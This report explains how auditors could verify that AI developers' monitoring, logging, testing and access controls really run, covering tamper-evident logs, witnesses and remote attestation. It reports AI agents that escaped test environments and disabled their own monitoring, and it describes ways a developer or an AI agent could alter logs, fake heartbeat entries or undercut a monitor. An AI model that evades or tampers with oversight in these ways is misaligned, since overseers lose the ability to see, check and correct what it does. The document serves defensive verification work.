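# Verifying that an AI developer's claimed safety processes are actually running

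## What developers claim and what it would mean to check it

The companies that build the most capable AI models say they monitor and record what those models do, test each model before use, and restrict who can copy it. Verifying these safety processes means finding out, from outside the company, whether they are running as described. This is more like auditing than AI research, because it involves comparing a company's account of itself with evidence. Much of the difficulty is in getting evidence that the company could not have arranged.

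Companies such as Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI are known in the field as frontier developers. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) count a system as frontier if its performance is no more than a year behind the best. They argue that publishing more information will not by itself let outsiders judge a developer's safety claims, because many of the details that matter are rightly confidential and take an expert to interpret. They want independent bodies with deep access to private information to check the claims, much as accounting firms audit company accounts. Regulators and academic researchers can check claims too, and the word "assessor" covers all of them.

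### The four processes

A monitor is software, often itself an AI model, that checks a model's activity for suspicious behavior. Developers use monitors mainly on agents, which are AI models that work through long tasks on their own by running commands, editing code and using other programs. The monitor reads the transcript of an agent's session, scores how suspicious it is and sends anything above a threshold to a person. It can do this in real time, when it can also stop an action, or offline, hours or days after the session ends. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published after several cases of its models breaking into real computer systems during security tests, says the company built a real-time monitor for its test environments. When a model tries to escape one, the monitor blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a human. The post says Anthropic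 also extended its offline monitoring to "most other forms" of internal agent use.

The other safety processes depend on logging. A log of agent activity typically holds the instructions the agent received, its replies, each command it ran, the model version, the account that started the session and the time. Offline monitors have only this log to work from, and people investigating an incident usually do too.

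Evaluations are tests that a developer runs on a model before putting it to use. Some measure capability, such as whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a network. Others measure conduct, such as whether the model deceives its users or cheats when a task is hard. The developer uses the results to help decide whether to deploy the model and with what safeguards. Developers also use some models internally that they never release. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes one such model, which Anthropic found noticeably better at many internal tasks and which had not gone through the full set of pre-deployment tests. A developer's promise covers a model like that only if it requires testing before internal use, not just before release.

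Access controls determine which people and programs can read a model's weights, the billions of numbers that make up the trained model. Someone who steals a copy of the weights can run the model without the developer's monitoring. Anthropic reports reducing the number of human and automated accounts with standing access, meaning permission that stays open rather than being granted for a single occasion, to systems that hold weights or customer data. It also reports setting its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default.

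### Where the claims appear

Developers make these claims mostly in safety frameworks, system cards and risk reports. A safety framework is a standing policy that lists the dangers a developer worries about, the capability levels at which each becomes serious, and what the developer will do when a model reaches them. A system card gives test results for a particular model. In a periodic risk report, the developer argues that its models pose a tolerable risk with safeguards in place. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) uses numbered claims to make its case about AI sabotage. One claim rests on experience with earlier models, and another on tests of whether current models behave as Anthropic intends.

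In an update that April, Anthropic rated the overall risk very low, though higher than for earlier models. It credited checks on training environments, alignment assessments, internal monitoring and security controls with keeping the risk down. Because the rating depends on these measures, turning off internal monitoring for a month would have left part of the argument unsupported, even if nothing went wrong.

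### Laws and pledges

Publishing such documents was voluntary until recently. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest frontier developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and issue a report with each new frontier model. They must also send state officials summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or compliance with the framework, except for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. The law also protects whistleblowers but does not require an outside audit.

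New York's RAISE Act, which legislators amended in 2026 to follow the California law closely, takes effect on January 1, 2027. In the European Union, companies can show that they meet their duties under the AI Act by following a Code of Practice. Signatories write a safety framework and send the European Commission's AI Office a report on each of their most capable models. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, on grounds that include supplying incorrect or misleading information in response to its requests.

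The White House accord of September 29, 2026 has less legal force but deals more directly with verifying safety processes. President Trump signed it with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) gives the fullest version of its wording. Each company is to run internal controls on its models and empower an internal team to check them. An independent auditor or evaluator is then to assess whether "the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended", and a board committee receives the reports.

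The accord creates no new regulatory requirements (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*), and the White House announced no means of enforcing it (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). The companies were already taking some of the steps in some form or had promised them before (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Still, six companies have now agreed in writing that an outsider should check whether their controls operate as intended. The accord is two pages long, including a page of signatures, and does not say how the outsider would do that.

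### What "running" means

"Our monitoring is running" sounds like one claim. It holds at least five, and an assessor can get a yes to some of them and a no to the rest:

- Does the process exist?
- Is it the version that the developer described?
- Does it cover everything it should?
- Are its records unaltered?
- Is anyone acting on its alerts?

Existence is the easiest to establish, since a demonstration is usually enough, but it is also the least informative. The version matters because a monitor can change a great deal while keeping the same name. Engineers may swap the model inside it for a cheaper one or raise the threshold at which it flags a session. Brundage and colleagues warn that ordinary changes like these can make an accurate audit finding misleading within days or weeks.

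Most publicly known failures so far concern coverage, the share of relevant activity that a safety process actually monitors. Anthropic runs filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The Next Web reports that from May 2025 to April 2026 those filters ran elsewhere but not on the platforms where outside contractors chat with the models and rate them. About 50,000 people had access to those platforms, and they generated some 133 million exchanges. Anthropic later had a model read every message the contractors had sent. Staff read the 62 high-risk transcripts that its own teams' activity and deliberate tests did not account for, and found no clearly concerning misuse. The company also concluded that other undiscovered gaps like this one were now more likely.

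For a monitor, coverage is a fraction:

coverage = sessions the monitor scored ÷ sessions that took place

The number of monitored sessions comes from the monitor's own records. The total number of sessions has to come from another source, because a session that bypassed the monitor may well have bypassed the log too. Greg Casar, a member of the US House of Representatives, faced this problem after Anthropic disclosed three break-ins that it had found by reviewing 141,006 test runs. In a follow-up letter, his office asked which period, models and types of evaluation those runs covered. It also asked whether the company could now affirm that there were no other incidents, but there was a fourth.

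That fourth incident is also relevant to alerts, because it sat unnoticed in the transcripts for months. It took place in January 2026, and Anthropic discovered it in August by searching roughly 481 million transcripts, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models that reached the open internet*. Anthropic also found that human reviewers had in some cases dismissed correct warnings about flawed training environments as false positives, so the environments stayed in use longer than they should have.

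Altered records are hard to detect because the developer writes the logs, stores them and hands them over, and an ordinary file keeps no record of its earlier contents.

### Running and working

None of the five questions is about whether the process is any good. Accountants have long separated that question from whether a process is running, and their terms are useful here. In a SOC 2 report, an independent accountant reports on the controls of a company that provides services to others and often holds their data, under a standard set by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. A Type I report gives the auditor's opinion on whether the controls were in place and suitably designed on a particular date. A Type II report covers a period, commonly three months to a year, and adds an opinion on operating effectiveness, meaning whether the controls worked as described throughout.

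Suppose a company requires a manager's approval for access to a certain system. In a Type I audit, the auditor reads the rule and checks the system's settings on a single date. In a Type II audit, the auditor gets a list of everyone who gained access during the year, samples perhaps 25 of them, and looks for each person's approval. If two have none, the report lists two exceptions. The test is unreliable if the list is incomplete, so auditors also check where the list came from, for the same reason that the bottom number needs checking.

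A published safety framework gives an outsider less than a Type I report would, because it describes a design without an independent opinion on it. The accord's signatories promised something closer to a Type II report.

The comparison is imperfect because someone either approved an access request or did not, whereas a monitor has an error rate. A monitor could read every session for a year, miss most of the sabotage in them, and still have operated exactly as its developer described. A clean result from an assessor therefore does not show whether the monitor catches what it should, which is a question for research on monitors. The assessor has to check the monitor's performance only if the developer's claim includes a figure for it, such as a detection rate.

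### How a claim comes to be untrue

As far as outsiders can tell, carelessness caused the contractor gap. It also caused a lapse that Anthropic found in its training runs. The company tries hard not to train on a model's written-out reasoning, because it fears this would teach the model to hide its thinking, but it had accidentally done so in a fraction of runs. In both cases, the people making the claim didn't know it was false.

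A misstatement is an error in the document, whether or not the process itself is working. For example, "most" in an engineer's notes may become "all" in the published report, or a description may stay in print after the system has changed. Anthropic had one of its models check the draft of its August risk report against internal records. The model wrote that one section was "more reassuring than the full record supports". Anthropic called the criticism fair but did not fully address it before publishing the report. It published the criticism as well.

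A developer that deliberately deceives can manipulate the evidence as well as the claim. It might edit logs, or show visitors a monitor that covers only part of its traffic. The examples above don't indicate how common this is, because nearly all of them come from a developer's own disclosures, and a company hiding a gap on purpose would not disclose it.

A method that finds honest mistakes can be useless against a developer that is trying to deceive. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) rated twenty mechanisms for monitoring, verifying and restricting the use of AI models once they are in operation. Fifteen use technology already in commercial production, but they are ready only if the company running the model cooperates. Ansari rated none of the twenty adequate against a highly capable state running the model itself. Brundage and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about auditing. Only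 the highest of their four levels of assurance rules out significant deception by the company, and the top two levels are not yet feasible.

The AI itself may also weaken the safety process, a possibility that bank auditors have not had to consider. In October 2026, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), OpenAI disclosed that agents running on its models had weakened its internal safety monitoring while carrying out tasks. A developer may therefore be honest and careful and still be wrong about its own systems. This exposure is growing. Claude, Anthropic's model, now writes a large majority of the company's production code, presumably including some of the code that its safety processes run on. Evidence that these processes are running therefore has to withstand tampering by the AI as well as by dishonest employees.

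### An invented developer

Real developers publish too little to show how a check would go from start to finish, so this section uses an invented developer, Larkfield. It runs 10 million internal agent sessions a month, or about four every second. It has published five claims, and any of them could be false even if nobody at Larkfield lied.

| Larkfield's claim | How it could be untrue by accident |
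|---|---|
| It logs every session | A new tool starts agents by a route that the logging system does not see |
| A monitor called Heron 4 scores every session | One team's sessions still go to Heron 3 |
| Staff read every flagged session within 24 hours | Reviewers under pressure close sessions they have only skimmed |
| A fixed suite of evaluations precedes internal use | Engineers test one version of a model and put a slightly later one into use |
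| Reading the weights takes two people's approval | An automated account older than the rule still has standing access |

At 10 million sessions a month, 99% coverage would leave 100,000 sessions unscored. If those sessions were also missing from the log, Larkfield would count 9.9 million sessions logged and 9.9 million scored, and would calculate its coverage as 100%.

The claims also affect one another. If Heron 4 flags one session in 10,000, staff have about 33 a day to read, which a small team can manage. If it flags one in 1,000, they have about 333, and the easiest way to keep the 24-hour promise is to raise the threshold for a flag. The promise would still be true, and an assessor who checked only reading times would see an improvement.

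### Hashes, commitments and signatures

Three tools from cryptography turn up in nearly every proposal for checking claims like Larkfield's.

A hash is a short, fixed-length fingerprint of data. SHA-256, a common hash function, turns any file, whether one word or a year of logs, into 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing a single comma gives a completely different one. Some different files must share a hash, because there are more possible files than hashes, but finding such a pair by trial and error would take around 2<sup>128</sup> attempts, far more than any computer could make.

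This makes a hash useful as a commitment, a published value that binds its author to data not yet revealed. Say Larkfield hashes its log at midnight each day and gives the hash to an assessor but keeps the log. In March the assessor asks for the log of January 9, hashes the file it receives and compares the result with the hash from January 9. If the two match, the file is the one Larkfield had that night; they will differ if Larkfield has since removed a session.

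Guessable data needs one more step. If Larkfield committed to an evaluation result by hashing the word "pass", anyone could hash "pass" and "fail" and see which one matched. So the developer picks a long random number *r*, joins it to the message *m* and publishes

*c* = H(*r* ‖ *m*)

where H is the hash function and ‖ means "followed by". Nobody can work back from *c* to the message without knowing *r*. When the time comes, Larkfield reveals both *r* and *m*, and anyone can recompute *c*. It cannot produce a different pair that fits.

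A digital signature shows who vouched for a piece of data. The signer holds a secret key and publishes a matching public key. Only the secret key can produce a valid signature on a given message, and anyone with the public key can check it. Larkfield could have each approver sign every request to read the weights, and an assessor could then confirm that two different keys had signed the same request. The signatures would be good evidence that both keys were used, but weaker evidence that two people approved the request. If one employee can use both keys, or a program signs automatically for both approvers, the signatures are valid even though the two-approval rule is not in force.

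A commitment has similar limits. It fixes what Larkfield wrote down and roughly when, but it doesn't show that the log is true or complete. With a single hash for the whole day, the assessor also needs the complete file of 333,000 sessions to check even one, and Larkfield will have good reason not to hand over much of that file.

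## Logs that show whether they have been altered

If Larkfield keeps its agent log in an ordinary database, an administrator can change any row, including its timestamp, and the changed row will look like one that nobody has touched. Many databases keep a history of changes, but Larkfield controls that history too, along with the backups and the permissions. An assessor who receives an export learns what the database held on the day of the export, but has to trust Larkfield that nobody altered the entries before then.

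With the nightly hash described above, Larkfield can still rewrite anything up to midnight, and checking one session requires the whole day's file. Tamper-evident logs address both problems. They can't stop a developer from deleting or changing records on its own machines, but they ensure that a change shows up when somebody checks.

### Chaining the entries

The simplest tamper-evident log is a hash chain. Each entry gets a chain value, computed from the entry itself and the chain value before it:

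*Y*<sub>j</sub> = H(*Y*<sub>j−1</sub> ‖ *entry*<sub>j</sub>)

The first entry uses a fixed starting value, such as a block of zeros. Each chain value feeds into the next, so the latest one depends on every entry in the log. If somebody changes entry 500 in a log of 10,000, every chain value from the 500th onward comes out different.

Chaining the log entries doesn't help an outsider much on its own. Someone who changes entry 500 can also recompute all the later values to produce a valid chain. The change is detectable only if someone else holds a chain value saved before the change, or if the person making it lacks something needed to redo the later entries.

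### Keys that are replaced and erased

In 1998, two cryptographers found a way to make sure that an intruder lacks something. Schneier and Kelsey, in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, consider a logging machine that an attacker may one day take over, and a trusted machine elsewhere that it contacts only occasionally. The two share a secret starting key, *A*<sub>0</sub>. For each new entry, the logging machine does four things:

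1. It computes the chain value *Y*<sub>j</sub>.
2. It uses the current key, *A*<sub>j</sub>, to compute an authentication code for *Y*<sub>j</sub>. This is a kind of hash that nobody can produce without the key.
3. It makes the next key by hashing the current one: *A*<sub>j+1</sub> = H(*A*<sub>j</sub>).
4. It erases *A*<sub>j</sub>.

An intruder who breaks in just after entry 500 finds key 501 but can't reverse the hash to recover key 500 or any earlier key. They can delete old entries but can't forge replacements. The trusted machine still has *A*<sub>0</sub>, so it can recompute every key and check every code.

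At an AI developer, the intruder could be one of the company's own agents, as at OpenAI. This scheme would stop an agent that gained control of a logging machine in March from rewriting February's entries, but it wouldn't protect any entries made after the takeover. Schneier and Kelsey point out that an attacker could log a phony break-in hours after the real one to make the entries in between look trustworthy.

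The scheme is much weaker against the developer itself. Larkfield sets up the logging machine, so it could keep a copy of *A*<sub>0</sub> and regenerate the whole log whenever it wanted.

### A tree instead of a chain

Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, assume that the log's owner may be dishonest from the first entry. The owner must sign and publish a commitment to the log each time it grows. Auditors can then challenge the owner to prove that a particular entry is in the log, or that the current log still contains everything in an earlier version.

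A hash chain can answer these challenges, but very inefficiently. Crosby and Wallach calculate that with a hash chain, proving that one randomly chosen event is in a log of 80 million events might take 800 MB of data, but their prototype did it with 3 KB.

The prototype uses a Merkle tree. The owner hashes each entry, then hashes those hashes in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and so on until a single value, the root, remains. Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that identify websites, uses essentially the same tree. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling (2021), in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, give exact rules for it. With eight entries it looks like this:

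```
                    R8
             /              \
         h1234              h5678
        /     \            /     \
      h12     h34        h56     h78
      / \     / \        / \     / \
    h1   h2 h3   h4    h5   h6 h7   h8
```

Here h3 is the hash of entry 3, and h34 is the hash of h3 followed by h4. (The actual rules put a 0 in front of each entry and a 1 in front of each pair before hashing, so that nobody can pass off a pair of hashes as an entry.) The owner signs a summary, called a checkpoint, that contains the root R8, the number of entries and the time.

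An inclusion proof shows that an entry is in the tree. Suppose an assessor holds the checkpoint for R8 and wants to check entry 3. Larkfield hands over the entry and three hashes: h4, h12 and h5678. The assessor then works up the tree:

1. Hash entry 3 to get h3.
2. Hash h3 with h4 to get h34.
3. Hash h12 with h34 to get h1234.
4. Hash h1234 with h5678 and compare the result with R8.

If they match, entry 3 was in the log, in third place and in this exact form, when Larkfield signed the checkpoint. The assessor hasn't seen any of the other seven entries. To pass off an altered entry 3, Larkfield would have to break the hash function by finding different data that produces the same root.

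A consistency proof shows that the log has only grown. Suppose the assessor also kept an older checkpoint, from when the log had six entries. Its root, R6, was the hash of h1234 with h56. Larkfield now supplies h1234, h56 and h78, and the assessor makes two calculations:

1. Hash h1234 with h56 and compare the result with R6.
2. Hash h56 with h78 to get h5678, then hash h1234 with h5678 and compare the result with R8.

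Both comparisons succeed only if the first six entries are the same in the two trees. If Larkfield had changed entry 2 in the meantime, h1234 would differ between the trees, and no single set of three hashes would produce both roots.

These proofs stay small because doubling the number of entries adds only one hash. Larkfield's 10 million sessions a month are fewer than 2<sup>24</sup> (about 16.8 million), so an inclusion proof needs at most 24 hashes, or 768 bytes at 32 bytes each. For a year of 120 million sessions, the maximum would be 27 hashes, or 864 bytes. With a hash chain, proving that a random entry is in one month's log would take about 160 MB on average, since the assessor would need a hash for each of the roughly 5 million entries after it.

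A consistency proof is at most one hash longer than the longest inclusion proof, so Larkfield's would be 800 bytes. An assessor who demanded one every minute would receive only about 35 MB a month. Frequent checks matter because, as Crosby and Wallach stress, a log's owner who knows that nobody will check a particular commitment can tamper with the entries it covers.

### Keeping everyone on the same log

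A dishonest owner could still pass all these checks by keeping two trees. Larkfield could show a regulator the full log and an assessor a version without one embarrassing session. Both would see valid signatures and proofs. This is called a split view, and the Certificate Transparency standard doesn't solve the problem. Laurie and colleagues conclude that users have to treat each log as a trusted third party until a separate mechanism does.

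People can compare checkpoints to find out whether Larkfield has shown them different versions of the log. If the regulator and the assessor hold checkpoints signed by Larkfield with different roots for the same log size, they have proof of cheating that Larkfield can't disown. Independent services called witnesses make this comparison routine. Each witness remembers the latest checkpoint it has seen from a log. When the log's owner presents a new one, the witness asks for a consistency proof and signs the checkpoint if the proof is valid. Assessors then accept only checkpoints that enough witnesses have signed.

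If a log has only three witnesses and each checkpoint needs two signatures, all three witnesses should be independent of the developer. Suppose Larkfield's log works this way. Two conflicting versions would need four signatures in total, so at least one witness would have to sign both, which an honest witness would refuse to do. But if Larkfield ran one of the witnesses, it could have that witness sign both versions and get a different honest witness to sign each one, and neither honest witness would notice.

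*Building a Transparent Keyserver*, Valsorda's step-by-step account of adding such a log to a small online service, gives the example of a looser rule, under which signatures from any three of ten witness operators are enough. A dishonest owner could get three operators to sign one version of the log and three others to sign a different one. To rule this out, whoever inspects the log needs to see signatures from at least eight of the ten, since any eight must include at least one of any three.

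Witnesses already exist, and some are free to use. Transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* describes 15 purpose-built devices held by trusted custodians around the world. A single team, Google's TrustFabric, is behind all of them, so they aren't equivalent to 15 independent organizations. Witnesses also never check what the entries contain, so they would sign a log full of nonsense as long as nobody changed the entries afterward.

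The signatures carry the witnesses' own timestamps, which help expose backdated entries. Larkfield controls its own clock, so it could write an entry in March and date it January 9. If independent witnesses signed a checkpoint on January 10, the entry would be missing from that checkpoint's tree, and the false date would be obvious. Outside timestamps also stop a log's owner from hiding recent entries by presenting an old checkpoint as the latest. Valsorda left this check out at first and later added it with 15 lines of code.

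A log that preserves the order of its entries also helps an assessor check Larkfield's claim that evaluations precede internal use. If the evaluation results are at position 6,200,000 and the first session with the new model is at position 6,450,000, Larkfield can't have added the results after logging that session. The order of the entries doesn't establish whether the results are genuine or came from the same model.

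### Holding a developer to records without reading them

Agent transcripts contain trade secrets, customers' data and employees' private messages, so Larkfield won't want to give an outsider 10 million of them. With a Merkle tree, Larkfield can put only a hash of each transcript in the log and keep the transcript itself. The assessor holds the checkpoints, which reveal nothing about the contents, and later asks for particular sessions by number. Larkfield then produces those transcripts with their inclusion proofs.

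Short or predictable entries need a random number added before hashing, as with the commitments described earlier. Schneier and Kelsey offer the option of encrypting each entry under its own key, which depends partly on the type of entry. Whoever holds the starting key can give a reviewer the keys to access approvals but not transcripts, for example.

The assessor may also want to check that it has received every entry of a particular kind. In Crosby and Wallach's method for this, each entry carries a label, and each hash higher in the tree also covers a summary of the labels below it. Larkfield could label flagged sessions 1 and all others 0, and record the sum at each higher level. If Heron 4 flags one session in 10,000, the top of the tree will show 1,000 for the month. Larkfield couldn't then hand over 990 flagged sessions and claim that they were the full set, because they wouldn't match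 the recorded total.

Deletion is harder to handle. Privacy law or company policy may require Larkfield to destroy old transcripts, and Ansari observes that monitoring individual queries affects users' privacy in a way that monitoring training runs does not. The hash of a deleted transcript stays in the log, but nobody can tell from it what the transcript said. Valsorda warns that, to an outsider, losing an original record looks the same as refusing to produce an incriminating one. An assessor would therefore want a deletion schedule agreed in advance, and would treat any record missing before its scheduled date as an exception. The labels also let an owner prove that it deleted only entries the agreed rules allowed it to delete.

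### Making an interruption visible

The methods so far protect only entries that exist. If Larkfield switched off its monitor for a month, the log might contain no monitoring entries for that month, and every proof would still be valid. Sequence numbers and regular "still running" entries let an assessor see such a gap.

Each machine that writes to the log numbers its own entries in order. If the log holds entries 4,017 and 4,019 from one machine but not 4,018, the missing entry was lost on its way to the log. An entry's position in the tree can't reveal this loss, because only entries that arrive are given one.

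Sequence numbers don't help when a machine stops writing, since the next entry might be due in a second or a week. So the machine also writes an entry at fixed intervals, whether or not anything has happened. Certificate Transparency has a similar rule for the log as a whole: if nothing new arrives within a set period, the log must sign the same root again with a fresh timestamp. Valsorda's service does this once a day.

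Heron 4 could write such an entry every minute, giving its version, its current threshold for a flag and the number of sessions it has scored since the previous entry. Larkfield runs about 230 sessions a minute. If the entries stop or the count falls to 40, the assessor has a reason to ask why. The assessor would also see at once if someone raised the threshold to reduce the reviewers' workload.

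Machines crash and networks fail, so gaps will often have innocent causes. Schneier and Kelsey's logs begin with an opening entry and end with a closing one, and a log that closes during a failed start-up records the reason. A log that stops without a closing entry is suspect. Larkfield could similarly log planned maintenance before it begins, which would leave the assessor with fewer unexplained gaps.

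A "still running" entry shows only that some program with the right key wrote it on time. A small script could keep writing these entries after the monitor had stopped. Including details that are hard to invent, such as the hashes of the sessions just scored, would catch a script left running by mistake, but not a developer determined to fake those details.

### What Certificate Transparency has caught

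Certificate Transparency is the best evidence that logs of this kind expose real failures. Companies called certificate authorities issue the certificates that websites use to prove their identity to browsers. A wrongly issued certificate can let an attacker impersonate a site. In 2011, attackers broke into the Dutch authority DigiNotar and issued hundreds of fraudulent certificates. Certificate Transparency, introduced afterward, records certificates in public logs, where the owner of a web address can look for ones it never requested.

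On September 14, 2015, a certificate authority belonging to Symantec issued a certificate of this kind for google.com. (Strictly, it was a pre-certificate, a signed announcement that a certificate will follow.) *Improved Digital Certificate Security* (Somogyi and Eijdenberg, 2015), published four days later, reports that Google had not requested it and found it in the logs. Symantec investigated and disclosed 23 test certificates issued without the domain owners' knowledge.

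*Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (Sleevi, 2015) reports that Google staff found several more after searching the logs for a few minutes. Symantec then carried out another audit and found a further 164 certificates for 76 web addresses, plus 2,458 for addresses that nobody had ever registered. Its first count had missed more than 99% of the total. Symantec seems to have been unable to work out the extent of its own error, even after a warning, and nothing in Sleevi's account suggests that it was hiding the rest. Outsiders with an independent record found certificates it had missed within minutes, which is probably the strongest argument for giving assessors of AI developers a similar record.

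A more recent case shows that problems recorded in a public log can go unnoticed when nobody checks it. Between February 2024 and August 2025, Fina, a Croatian certificate authority, issued 12 certificates without permission for 1.1.1.1, the address of a widely used service run by the internet company Cloudflare. According to Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025), Fina said the certificates were for internal testing, and Cloudflare found no evidence of misuse. The certificates were in the public logs, but Cloudflare learned of them only in September 2025, after other people noticed them.

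Cloudflare runs a service that alerts its customers to this kind of problem. But the service didn't raise alerts for certificates issued to numerical addresses, and Cloudflare hadn't turned on alerts for all of its own domains because its filtering was too crude to cope with the volume. It also mishandled the first two reports. A log helps only if someone reads it, and Cloudflare, which has far more expertise than most companies, failed to do so for over a year and a half.

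### What it would cost an AI developer

No frontier developer appears to have announced a log of this kind for its agents' activity, so there are no measurements from one. Brundage and colleagues come close to describing a use for such a log. They want automated monitoring of things that change quickly, such as a system's configuration, and they want audit findings to expire when the assumptions behind them no longer hold. If Larkfield logged every change to Heron 4, an assessor could use the log to identify the day its last finding expired.

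Figures from other systems suggest that computing power would not be an obstacle. Crosby and Wallach's prototype handled 1,750 events a second on a single processor core in 2009, and 10,500 when they moved the signing elsewhere. Larkfield starts about four sessions a second, so even if it logged 200 separate commands for each, it would write fewer than 800 entries a second. A month of session hashes takes up 320 MB, and the whole tree about twice that.

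Using witnesses adds little delay or code. Valsorda's service waits less than a second for their signatures, and the log, the privacy protections and the witnesses together took fewer than 500 lines of code. A large developer can also choose how often to publish a checkpoint for witnesses to sign. If Larkfield published one every minute, it could still alter the 230 or so sessions since the last checkpoint without being detected. Publishing one every second would reduce that to about four.

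The larger burdens are likely to be organizational. Larkfield would have to keep transcripts for as long as an assessor might ask for them, guard the random numbers that go with the hashes, and explain every gap. Its engineers' mistakes would also stay on the record, because engineers can correct an entry only by adding another.

### Unaltered, complete and true

A log that passes every check is unaltered, but it may be incomplete. In the earlier example, 100,000 of Larkfield's sessions bypassed both the monitor and the log. If the log were a Merkle tree, the other 9.9 million sessions would still have valid inclusion proofs, every checkpoint would be consistent with the last, and every witness would have signed.

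The entries may also be false. If one team's sessions still go to Heron 3 and the software labels every score "Heron 4", the log will preserve the wrong label. *Interesting bit of a quote* (Travis H., 2006) reproduces a 2006 message in which Kelsey acknowledged that such logs work only "if the logging machine is honest when the logs are written."

An accurate log entry can still be of little use to an assessor. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) reports that 45.6% of organizations run AI agents on shared access keys, and that only 21.9% give agents their own identities. If several of Larkfield's agents shared one key, the log would show which key was used to read the model weights but not which agent used it.

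Certificate Transparency has a way to discourage authorities from leaving certificates out of its logs, and AI developers have no equivalent. Many browsers reject a certificate unless it comes with signed promises from at least two logs to include it, so a certificate issued without them is nearly useless. This protection works only where software enforces the rule. Most programs that use 1.1.1.1 don't check for logging, and Cloudflare called it lucky that Fina had logged its certificates at all.

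The browser, the authority, the log and the website usually belong to different organizations, and each has reasons to check on the others. Larkfield starts the sessions, writes the entries and runs the log itself. It could imitate the browsers by having its internal tools refuse commands from any session without a receipt from the log, which would prevent most accidental gaps. But Larkfield also runs those tools and could turn the rule off. An assessor would need a count of sessions from an independent source, or a signed record from the hardware of which software it had loaded.

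## Remote attestation: proving which software is running

Some processors can sign a statement of which software they have loaded, using a key that the machine's owner isn't supposed to be able to read or use. In remote attestation, someone elsewhere requests this statement and checks it. An assessor can then check which monitor is running without taking Larkfield's word for it, but has to trust the company that made the chip.

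### Secure enclaves

Whoever controls an ordinary server can read and change everything on it. In a data center, most software runs inside virtual machines, which are simulated computers that share one set of hardware. A program called the hypervisor manages them and can normally read their memory. A secure enclave prevents the hypervisor and its administrators from reading that memory.

Chip makers built enclaves largely for cloud customers who wanted to use another company's machines without exposing their data. Early versions such as Intel's SGX protected a single application, had little memory and needed specially written software. Intel's newer TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect an entire virtual machine, so ordinary programs can run inside with few changes. Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, credits this change with making enclaves practical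 for AI. (TEE stands for trusted execution environment, another name for an enclave.)

*Intel TDX Demystified* (2023) explains how the processor protects a virtual machine's memory. When the machine starts, the processor generates a random key for it and encrypts everything the machine writes to its private memory. The key never leaves the encryption hardware. A hypervisor that tries to read this memory gets only zeros. It can still overwrite the memory, but the hardware marks the altered part, and the virtual machine shuts down when it next reads that part. An administrator can therefore stop the virtual machine but can't change its contents without being detected.

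Large AI models run mainly on graphics processors (GPUs) and similar chips, which have their own memory. NVIDIA's recent GPUs have a confidential computing mode that extends the enclave to the GPU. According to *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (2025), NVIDIA's H100 needs a host processor with TDX or SEV-SNP to use this mode. The host processor and the GPU encrypt the traffic between them. The GPU also has its own identity key and produces its own report, so an assessor has two sets of evidence to check.

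The protection can have little effect on speed. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compared the same work with the protection on and off, on one server with eight NVIDIA B200s. With well-configured software, models answered requests about 1–3% more slowly. With standard software, the slowdown was 30–40%, mostly because each small instruction to the GPU took longer and the software sent many of them. Training slowed by 10–13%. Asad and Grunseid work for a company that sells confidential computing, and they didn't test whether the protection holds.

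Model size is a bigger obstacle. The eight B200s have about 1.5 terabytes of usable memory in total, but the weights of the most powerful models take up several terabytes. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), an account of a research meeting on verifying AI development, describes current confidential computing as typically unsuitable for running such models at scale. But a monitor can be smaller than the model it monitors, so Larkfield might be able to run Heron 4 in an enclave even if its largest agents had to run outside one.

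### Attestation step by step

Suppose that Larkfield tells an assessor that a certain server runs Heron 4 inside an Intel TDX enclave. The check has five steps:

1. **The chip gets an identity.** The manufacturer burns a unique secret into each processor. Keys that depend on this secret certify an attestation key, which signs reports. Intel issues a certificate that connects the chain to a genuine Intel chip.
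2. **Each layer of software measures the next.** Before the virtual machine starts, Intel's trusted software hashes the machine's start-up program and locks the result in a register. The start-up program hashes the operating system before handing over control, and the operating system can do the same for the application.
3. **The assessor sends a nonce.** This is a long random number that nobody could have predicted.
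4. **The processor reports.** The enclave requests a report that contains the measurements and the nonce. A separate Intel enclave on the same server confirms that the report came from this processor and signs it with the attestation key. The signed report is known as a quote.
5. **The assessor checks the quote.** The nonce must match, the signatures must lead back to Intel, and Intel must not have revoked any of the keys. The chip's own firmware must be up to date, since older versions may have known weaknesses. Lastly, the measurements must equal the values that the assessor expects for Heron 4.

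The measurements of the later layers go into four registers that work like the hash chain of a tamper-evident log. Software can add to a register but can't remove anything from it, so a malicious program can't erase the evidence that it was loaded. *RFC 9334* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues), the Internet Engineering Task Force's description of how attestation systems fit together, stresses that no layer should be able to alter the record of itself. A rigged operating system could lie about the application it loads, but the layer below would already have measured the operating system, and that measurement wouldn't match the expected value.

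The nonce proves that the quote is new. Without it, Larkfield could save a good quote in January and send it again in March after replacing the monitor.

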